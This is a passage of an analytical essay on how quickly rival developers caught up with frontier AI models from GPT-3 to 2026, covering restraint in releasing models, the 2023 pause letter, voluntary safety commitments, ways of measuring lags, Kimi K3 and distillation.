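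This matters for the argument about restraint, because a leader who slows down may slow its followers too. It also suggests that OpenAI protected the wrong thing, if it wanted to keep rivals at a distance, because it kept the trained model secret but publicized the idea. The GPT-3 paper drew little attention at first, since OpenAI wrote it in a deliberately dull style and skipped the usual blog post. Interest rose sharply in July 2020, when early customers began to show on Twitter what GPT-3 could do. Cottier ranks publicity as the factor that sped up the followers most, followed by sponsored computing and then free software for training large models. The most important of these tools was NVIDIA's Megatron, which started as the code for the 8.3-billion-parameter model of 2019.

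Withholding GPT-3, though, kept its capability from the public much more effectively than withholding GPT-2 had. In November 2022, thirty months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 percent confident that nobody could simply download a model uncontroversially better than GPT-3. Cost is probably the main reason. Copying GPT-2 cost $50,000 in computing, and even the cheap attempt to copy GPT-3 cost 34 times as much for its final run alone.

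Image generators fit the same pattern. Stable Diffusion, which the startup Stability AI released in August 2022, rivalled an image generator that OpenAI had announced that April. Cottier estimated that Stable Diffusion cost about 1/36 as much to train as GPT-3, because it took about a sixth as much computing and was trained on newer chips. Stability AI had also tried to stage its release, but the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered access through its own servers, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

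### A headcount for 2020 to 2022

The counts below include every developer that had trained a model at GPT-3's level by the end of the year, even if it had not released or announced the model. A joint project counts once. The left column includes only clear cases, the middle column adds plausible and probable matches, and the right column also adds developers that matched only GPT-3's size.

| End of year | Clearly at GPT-3's level | With plausible matches | With size only |
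|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 2021 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 2022 | 5 | 10 | 13 |

The clear cases are OpenAI and DeepMind in 2020, Google Research and the Microsoft–NVIDIA project in 2021, and Anthropic in 2022, all in the United States or Britain. Anthropic isn't in Cottier's survey, but its chatbot Claude belongs on the list. Including plausible matches adds China, South Korea and Israel from 2021, and counting by size alone adds France in 2022. Cottier stopped searching in September 2022, so the last row is a minimum.

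The bar stays at GPT-3's level throughout, so the allowed lag grows from seven months at the end of 2020 to 31 months at the end of 2022. Far fewer developers were close to the actual frontier in late 2022, probably just OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and Anthropic. Google's parent company owned DeepMind, so counting by owner gives three.

Nobody outside the labs could have known at the time how many players were at the frontier in 2020, because DeepMind finished Gopher that December and published nothing about it for a year. Cottier thinks the paper could have come out nine months sooner, and that DeepMind waited partly to keep a powerful model from spreading. So the first follower to overtake GPT-3 also held back, and OpenAI's lead looked safer to outsiders than it was.

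### ChatGPT: a rival moves first

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Its model came from the GPT-3.5 series, the successors to GPT-3, and OpenAI's paying customers could already use similar models. The release therefore hardly advanced the frontier of capability, but it let anybody with a web browser talk to such a model. Within five days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had a million users.

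Google had been building chatbots for years. In January 2020 it described one called Meena but declined to open a public demonstration, citing safety and bias. It presented a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and from August 2022 let small groups of people try limited demonstrations of it. DeepMind published a paper on a chatbot called Sparrow in September 2022 but didn't release the chatbot.

Google's motives are less certain. CNBC reported that Google's leaders told a staff meeting in December 2022 that mistakes would damage the company's reputation more than a startup's. A chatbot could also have threatened its profitable search advertising. Either motive is compatible with restraint, but a company that holds back for commercial reasons can stop doing so when those reasons change.

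Google's approach changed within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red", and in January 2023 that an internal presentation included a proposal to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, once the quality was good enough. If he is right, ChatGPT only brought the release forward, but his account may be biased because he was explaining why Google had come second.

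Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published a paper in April 2022 on how it had trained a conversational assistant with human feedback, so it clearly had some kind of chatbot seven months before ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research rather than release it. It said it was now starting to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Claude came out within a week of that statement, on 14 March 2023.

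This account is plausible, but it comes from an interested party, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have announced the decision at the time. A young company might also have lacked the staff or computing power to serve millions of users. If the account is accurate, Anthropic's restraint was conditional from the start. Holding Claude back could keep the public frontier lower only while nobody else had released anything as good, and ChatGPT's release largely removed that reason for waiting. This resembles the strategy in Han and colleagues' model of starting safe and then copying the opponent.

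There is some evidence that OpenAI acted out of the same kind of worry. The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that its leaders had hurried ChatGPT out partly because they feared rivals would release chatbots first. The report relied on unnamed insiders, so it deserves some caution. If it is true, the fear of being second helped end restraint at three companies before any of them had seen another company abandon it.

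Weaker chatbots had not had this effect. In August 2022 Meta had released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot built on OPT-175B, to the American public. Google did not declare an emergency, and Anthropic did not release Claude. They changed course only in response to a product that came from a near-equal and that people liked.

Who had to cooperate therefore depended on what restraint was supposed to achieve. Keeping a model like GPT-2 out of circulation required the cooperation of everyone who could obtain $50,000 of computing. Copying GPT-3 was expensive enough to keep that group small for at least two years. In both cases, followers were copying a leader. Keeping good chatbots off the market in 2022 required only three companies to hold back, and one of them ended the restraint without having to copy anyone.

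## 2023 and 2024: rivals catch up with GPT-4

At the end of 2022, three companies were probably at the frontier. When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it became the only one. GPT-4 scores 125.8 in a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that includes models from before 2023. The best earlier model from any other company, Google's unreleased PaLM, scores 114.6, and Meta's LLaMA-65B, released less than three weeks before GPT-4, scores 109.0. Anthropic's first Claude isn't in the index, but Claude 2, released that July, was still almost seven points behind GPT-4.

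Excluding the "reasoning" models that appeared in late 2024, the best score rose by only about six points a year in this period, so the eleven-point lead equaled almost two years of progress. By the end of 2024, eight other developers had closed the gap.

### Who held the top score

These are the models that set a new record in 2023 and 2024, according to the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026. (Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch AI refits the index, which is why GPT-4 has 126.2 here.)

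| Date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
| 12 Sept 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 |

Anthropic held the top score for about four months in total, and OpenAI held it for the rest. Google never held it in these two years, though from September 2024 it traded first place with Anthropic among models that don't reason. Reasoning models, such as the o1 models, spend extra computation working through a problem before they answer.

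Most of these changes of leader are too small to take seriously. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by 0.3 points, while GPT-4's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1. The table does show that the public frontier barely moved for almost a year after GPT-4. This made it much easier for the followers to catch up.

### Who matched GPT-4, and when

The next table gives each developer's first model to score at least as high as the original GPT-4.

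| Developer | Country | Model | Date | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 11.5 |
| Google | US and UK | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14 May 2024 | 14 |
| Meta | US | Llama 3.1-405B | 23 July 2024 | 16 |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 16 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen2.5-72B | 19 Sept 2024 | 18 |
| Microsoft | US | Phi-4 | 12 Dec 2024 | 21 |
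| xAI | US | Grok-2 | 12 Dec 2024 | 21 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 21 |

These months are imprecise because they depend on which version of GPT-4 rivals are compared with. OpenAI updated GPT-4 in June 2023, and the updated version scores only 121.9. Measured against that version, Anthropic is still the first to catch up, but Meta's date moves to April 2024, and the date of the first Chinese match moves from September to May, when DeepSeek released its V2 model.

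Google's lag is probably shorter than the table shows. Epoch AI doesn't rate Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023, and it rates only later versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which first came out in February 2024. It also rates only the December 2024 version of Grok-2, so xAI may have caught up sooner too.

Five of the eight models had open weights. The first was Llama 3.1-405B, which gave the public a downloadable model at GPT-4's level in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. By comparison, 30 months after GPT-3 came out, no model clearly better than it was available for download. Once Llama 3.1-405B was released, no agreement among developers could have taken GPT-4's level of capability out of circulation.

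### A headcount for 2023 and 2024

The standard for counting frontier developers has to rise as the best models improve. A developer counts here if, by 31 December, it had released a model at least as good as the best one anyone had released by a date a given number of months earlier.

| Allowed lag | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 | 6 |
| 12 months | 2 | 9 |

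At the end of 2023, OpenAI was the only frontier player unless the allowed lag was long enough to lower the bar to GPT-3.5. With that lower bar, Anthropic also counts. Mistral misses it by 0.4 points, and Google and the Chinese startup 01.AI miss it by no more than two, so the count could easily have been five instead of two.

A year later, six developers were within six months of the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and DeepSeek. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba missed that cutoff by about one point but were within twelve months. OpenAI was again the only developer within three months, because nobody else had released a model as good as o1-mini by the end of the year. But others were already working on reasoning models. DeepSeek previewed one ten weeks after o1-mini, Alibaba released one eight days after that, and Google followed in December.

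Users' opinions suggest a similar situation in 2023 but more competitors in 2024. In *Stuff we figured out about AI in 2023*, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) was surprised that nobody had beaten GPT-4 and concluded that OpenAI had some substantial tricks it hadn't shared. A year later, in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) counted 18 organisations with a model above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. They included Amazon, Tencent, Cohere, Zhipu AI and Princeton University. Cottier had found no university that built even a GPT-3-like model by itself, so Princeton most likely started from somebody else's open-weight model.

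Eight of the nine developers in the twelve-month count are also on Willison's list. The exception is Microsoft, which is in the count only because of Phi-4, a small model that was less than three weeks old at the time and may have been better at benchmarks than at anything else.

### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated eight days after GPT-4's release. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people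 signed. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter didn't explain how to verify a pause.

The open letter's request to "all AI labs" was much broader than necessary. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) acknowledged that the request concerned only "a very small pool". OpenAI could obviously have trained a stronger system than GPT-4. Google could have too. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much computation as GPT-4, and since Google announced the model that December, it was probably training it, or preparing to, during the six months of the proposed pause. Anthropic was a plausible third, but it was still raising the money to train one.

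OpenAI might not have had to change anything to comply with the letter. In April, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, and in May he told a Senate hearing under oath that it had no plans to start in the next six months. If so, following the letter would have held Google back more than OpenAI. The signatures from inside the industry probably put little pressure on either company's leaders, judging by those The Decoder picked out: the head of Stability AI, whose language models were far below GPT-4, and three researchers at DeepMind.

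Given the lags above, a six-month pause in the capabilities available to the public would have needed only OpenAI. No rival matched GPT-4 within nine months, and the public frontier did not advance for longer than the letter asked. A one-year pause would also have needed Anthropic and probably Google, an 18-month pause Meta and Mistral as well, and a two-year pause all nine developers. This assumes that the followers would have moved at the same speed with or without a pause.

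But the letter asked for a pause in training, which comes before release. OpenAI had kept GPT-4 private for about six months after training it. Google could likewise have finished training a stronger model during the six-month pause and released it later. So the pause the institute asked for probably needed Google's participation too, and someone would have had to check what Google was doing inside its data centres.

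A pause at GPT-4's level would have stopped OpenAI while leaving every lab below that level free to catch up. Six months of progress at the frontier was only about three points on Epoch AI's index, but losing them would have shortened OpenAI's lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is less careful when its lead is shorter. The pause could still have been worthwhile if it had led to safety rules that all the labs followed, but without such rules they would have resumed a closer race.

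Nobody adopted the pause, and the Future of Life Institute turned to asking for laws in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

### A signatory who joined the race

Elon Musk, who had helped create OpenAI and left its board in 2018, signed the letter. According to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*, a business filing shows that he had founded X.AI Corporation on 9 March, 13 days before the letter's date. He launched the company publicly as xAI on 12 July. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) reported that he had by then bought thousands of Nvidia processors for it. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the rival startup Inflection AI, told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone who signed a call for a pause while trying to accelerate his own effort.

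Musk didn't break the terms of the letter, because xAI had nothing close to GPT-4 for well over a year. The letter would have suited him for the same reason, since a limit on the leaders helps a newcomer, whatever the newcomer's motives. xAI did not exist as a developer when the institute was deciding who the key actors were, but by the end of 2024 it was one of the six developers within six months of the frontier. A longer pause would have needed some way to bring in companies that were unknown when it began.

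### Forecasts of a closed frontier

In 2023 some people in the industry expected newcomers to be shut out. In April, TechCrunch reported on an Anthropic fundraising document that predicted the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. It isn't clear whether "anyone" meant every rival or only new entrants. In May, Altman told the Senate hearing that only a small number of companies could train the most advanced models, and GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted regulators to focus on them.

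Altman made his best-known remark on the subject in India in June, when a former Google executive asked him how an Indian startup might build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like OpenAI's own). Altman answered that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", and that it was their job to try anyway. Zee News quotes him as saying he believed both. Back in India in February 2025, he said that people had taken the remark out of context. Storyboard18 reports that he said he had been talking about cost, and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models.

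Altman's remark has held up fairly well for small teams with little money. Of the eight developers that matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024, four were or belonged to technology giants (Google, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba), and Anthropic and xAI were raising billions of dollars. DeepSeek fits the remark least well. At the end of 2024, Willison asked whether a Chinese developer had trained the best available model for less than $6 million. But that figure covers only the final training run, and the whole project would have cost several times more, as with GPT-3.

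It was wrong within a year as a forecast that OpenAI's lead would last. Anthropic's forecast was about a later period, so the events of 2023 and 2024 can't show whether it was right, but the early signs are against it. The highest-scoring model of 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and by mid-August 2026 seven other developers, including three in China, had released models that scored at least as high. Anthropic was also trying to raise money when it made the forecast, and an opportunity that is about to end gives investors a good reason to hurry.

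### Why newcomers got in

The forecasters were right that frontier models would take more compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that xAI's Grok-3, released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 22 times as many. But the forecasters seem to have underestimated how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model would fall. Alibaba matched GPT-4 using 7.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 40 percent of GPT-4's total. DeepSeek-V2 came within two points of GPT-4 using about a twentieth of that total.

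Rivals caught up partly because knowledge spread, much of it through people changing jobs. xAI listed 12 men at its launch, including Musk, and most of them had previously worked at Google or DeepMind. OpenAI could keep its methods out of its papers, but the industry as a whole had no way to stop experienced researchers from leaving to start or join another company. Open-weight models also helped.

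The other part of the explanation is money. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by July 2023. Inflection and Anthropic had together raised more than $1.7 billion in the preceding few months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, tech giants join White House initiative to address AI risks* (2023). By May 2024, xAI was looking for $6 billion, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI*. The rising cost of entry didn't keep competitors out, because GPT-4's success had convinced investors that it was worth paying.

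By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly half of GPT-4's total. They came from 12 developers, including the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu AI and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several of the 12 never ranked near the top in capability, so money and chips alone weren't enough to get there. Alibaba and DeepSeek aren't among the 12, which suggests that a limit on training computation at GPT-4's scale would have missed two of the most capable followers.

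### Seven signatories, then sixteen

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists their promises, including security tests before release, sharing information about risks and investing in cybersecurity. Of the seven, only OpenAI had a model at GPT-4's level at the time.

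In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the White House seven plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu AI. By then, three of the sixteen had matched GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had done so a week earlier.

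The lists look better in hindsight, because by the end of 2024, five of the seven companies on the White House list and seven of the sixteen on the Seoul list had matched GPT-4.

| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 | 16 |
| At GPT-4's level when they signed | 1 | 3 |
| At GPT-4's level by the end of 2024 | 5 | 7 |
| Developers at that level by the end of 2024 that had not signed | 4 | 2 |

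Alibaba and DeepSeek, the first Chinese developers to match GPT-4 on the index, were the two absent from Seoul. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese signatory. It was a serious developer, since it had trained at GPT-4's scale and was on Willison's list, but its promise did not bind the other two. The British government added more organisations to the list of signatories by February 2025.

At Seoul, sixteen companies promised that in the most extreme circumstances they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below a threshold. This is weak evidence that they can agree on restraint, because each company was to set its own threshold, with advice from governments and others, and no company's promise depended on what the others did. Adding a seventeenth company to an agreement like that adds almost no burden for the first sixteen. Adding one to a joint pause does burden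 the others, which would be a problem for the proposals of 2026.

Having fewer developers didn't guarantee compliance either. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet provided that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

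## 2025 and 2026: how far behind the followers are

By the end of 2024 Alibaba and DeepSeek had matched GPT-4, but OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models, and it wasn't clear how hard those would be to copy. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek's R1 scores 139 in Epoch AI's data, between OpenAI's o1-mini (137), which was four months older, and the full o1 (143), which was one month older. So DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's first reasoning models but not its best one. Alibaba passed o1 in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. Chinese developers had taken longer to match GPT-4, at least 14 months.

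R1 changed opinions about how many developers could compete, mainly because it seemed to need so little computation. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fifth of GPT-4's total, although it scores almost 14 points higher. xAI's Grok 3 came out a month later with about the same score, but training it took roughly a hundred times as much computation. DeepSeek also published R1's weights and explained how it trained the model, which was to have it attempt problems whose answers a computer could check and reinforce the correct attempts.

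The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that OpenAI unintentionally helped DeepSeek. Researchers had long suspected that models would do better if they computed for longer before answering. OpenAI kept its method secret, but the release of o1 showed that the idea worked, so competitors could concentrate on it. The American lead had rested largely on chips, data and money, but the contest now shifted towards algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. As evidence that ideas also moved from China to the United States, Arbel and Tokson cite reports that Meta set up "war rooms" to reverse-engineer DeepSeek's techniques.

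R1 is weaker evidence that *anyone* can join the race. The figure for its training leaves out failed experiments, and DeepSeek built R1 on V3, its own model at GPT-4's level. DeepSeek was already close behind when it quickly copied the new method. A newcomer would first have had to build a model like V3 or download V3 itself.

### How to measure a lag

Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American models by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model, found the last date on which the best American model had been no better, and counted the time between the two dates. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal.

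A lag measured this way drops when a follower releases a better model, then grows by one day every day until the next such release. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months and rising. Measuring just after a Chinese release gives a much smaller number than measuring just before one, even if nothing else about the two countries has changed.

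Governments have begun to make their own estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from June by Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI.

| Follower | Leader | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | US models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
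| Open-weight models | Closed models | Jan 2023 to Oct 2025 | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Closed models | Jan to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US models | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | US models | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |

The lag in one of the first two rows is twice the lag in the other, even though the rows cover almost the same years and nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. This is partly because some open-weight models are American. By Epoch AI's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until o1-mini came out. The open-weight analysis also averaged over levels of capability instead of days, and it counted any statistical tie as catching up.

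The estimated lag depends on how ties are treated. For 2026, Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. If it had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months instead of four. The apparent rise from 3.5 to four months is probably not a real change, since the methods differ and the earlier estimate had a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

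The choice of tests can matter even more. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. It came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics problems. But it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on a private test of rewriting programs in another language, and 46 percent to 79 on a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles. Eight months seems the better estimate. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and developers can't easily tune a model for questions they have never seen.

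There is some evidence that followers gained ground in 2026, at least in hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), found that recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

### A gap in points and a gap in months

Epoch AI also measured the distance between open and closed models in points on its index: eight points on average in early 2026, against seven in the October 2025 analysis. On a chart with time along the bottom and capability up the side, the lag in months is the horizontal distance between the two lines and the gap in points is the vertical distance. The slope of the leaders' line connects them:

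gap in points ≈ lag in years × points the frontier gains per year

Since September 2024 the frontier has gained about 14 points a year, so an eight-point gap equals about seven months, close to the six months from the stricter test. At six points a year, the rate for models that don't reason, the same gap would equal 16 months. If a follower stayed seven months behind while the frontier sped up from the slower rate to the faster one, the gap would grow from 3.5 points to about eight.

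The gap in points and the lag in months can also diverge overnight. On 11 September 2024, Llama 3.1-405B was two points below the best closed model, close enough for a tie. The next day OpenAI released o1-mini, and the gap grew to almost nine points. The lag was still practically zero months, because the frontier had been at Llama's level the day before.

The lag in months is roughly the time available to prepare before a second developer has the same dangerous capabilities. The gap in points is closer to a measure of how much more the leader's model can do in the meantime. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, or about 14 times the odds, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

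### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the parameters by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the day after the announcement. On the leaderboard Arena, K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites, and it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, for text overall. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he thought K3 had overturned the common view that China was six to eight months behind.

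Moonshot AI acknowledges in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but puts it ahead of the other models tested. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) reviewed the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had published. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested hacking, biology or serious mathematics.

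scaling01 then estimated K3's lag on two different indexes. One is from the company Artificial Analysis, which ranked K3 third in the world, and the other is Epoch AI's. For each, scaling01 compared K3 with the nearest American models above and below it, and also compared the long-run trends of the two countries.

| Index | Nearest American models | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
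| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

K3 is good at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index is a better guide to general capability, though K3's score of 155.5 (90 percent interval 153.9 to 158.2) is scaling01's own preliminary calculation. Based on Epoch AI's scores for earlier American models, the ends of that interval correspond to lags of about seven and three months. A lag of a few weeks therefore looks unlikely, but four months and six are both quite possible. The blogger Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the preliminary score lies exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. If so, K3 was about what people should have expected.

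The British and American governments' testers were less impressed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and four publicly released closed models had also completed it by then. If the concern is whether a model can complete such an attack at all, being months behind in general may not matter much.

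### Released models and hidden ones

All of these comparisons use models that the testers could get hold of. scaling01 argued that K3 looked close partly because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back their most capable models, given their skill at hacking and an uncertain legal situation. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic's employees had access to it from 24 February 2026, selected partners got it on 7 April, and the public got Fable 5, a model with nearly the same estimated score, in June. Anyone who dates that level of capability by its public release is more than three months late. (scaling01 warns that the employees may have had a different version in February.)

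But followers have unreleased models too. Moonshot AI used an early version of K3 for most of its work on making chips run AI code faster, well before anyone outside the company could try it. The gap between the real lag and the public one depends on how much longer the leader keeps its models private than the follower does. If a leader waits four months to release a model and a follower waits one, the real lag is three months longer than the public one. If both wait four months, the public lag is right. American companies probably wait longer, since they do more safety testing. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary. They may also start to keep them private for longer.

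scaling01 also distinguished between looking backward and looking forward. Looking backward, the question is how long ago the leaders were where K3 is now, and the answer was about five months. Looking forward, the question is how long followers will take to reach the leaders' current level. If Chinese progress stays on trend, a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave it to partners, with a range of nearly nine to 14 months. The forward lag is longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump. It is also much less certain, because it rests on a straight line drawn through past releases and on an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

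The picture in December 2026 was similar. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), K3's successor matched the level of an American closed model within 93 days on one index. On the Artificial Analysis index it was still 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models. (Those points are not comparable with Epoch AI's.)

### Cheaper training

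In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give one reason why followers keep up. Chips get cheaper and training methods improve, so the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls. Every year, more developers can afford a level that only the richest could afford before, which the paper calls the access effect. The same improvements also let the richest developers get more from their own budgets, which it calls the performance effect. As a result, old capabilities spread while the largest investors continue to reach new ones first.

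A small calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a leader always has R times as much compute as a follower, and that better chips, better methods and bigger budgets together make each developer's training G times as effective every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, where Gᵗ = R, so

t = log R / log G.

A leader with ten times the compute is 2.1 years ahead if G is 3, one year ahead if G is 10 and eight months ahead if G is 30. Faster progress shortens the lag in months, but the leader still has ten times the compute. A follower can therefore seem to be catching up when only the speed of the whole field has changed.

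Pilz, Heim and Brown concluded that the largest investors would usually be the first to discover dangerous capabilities, so their decisions about testing and release matter most at that point. Governments could use the time before those capabilities spread to build defences. The record since 2023 fits this argument quite well. In Epoch AI's data up to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and developers with much less compute matched the older frontier models within months. R1 fits less well, because DeepSeek trained it with far less computation than was used for Grok 3. Compute clearly isn't the only thing that determines the order of developers. The argument also depends on followers being unable to use the leader's compute directly, but distillation lets them do so by training on answers from a model that somebody else paid to build.

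### Distillation

Arbel and Tokson summarize Anthropic's most detailed accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run campaigns of more than 16 million exchanges with its models. They add that DeepSeek's V3 has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In December 2025, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Chinese laboratories used distillation to make up for their lack of compute (*Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, 2025). The White House has since published a memo on what it also calls distillation attacks.

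DeepSeek denies part of this. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from web pages, some of which contain text written by other companies' AI. That could explain why V3 sometimes identifies itself as ChatGPT, so the jokes are poor evidence of a deliberate campaign. The thousands of fraudulent accounts are much better evidence, if Anthropic traced them correctly.

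The benefit of distillation is harder to estimate. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of V3's nearly 15 trillion training tokens. But developers use such examples late in training, when a small amount of good data can change a model's behaviour a lot. A follower can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, which takes far less text.

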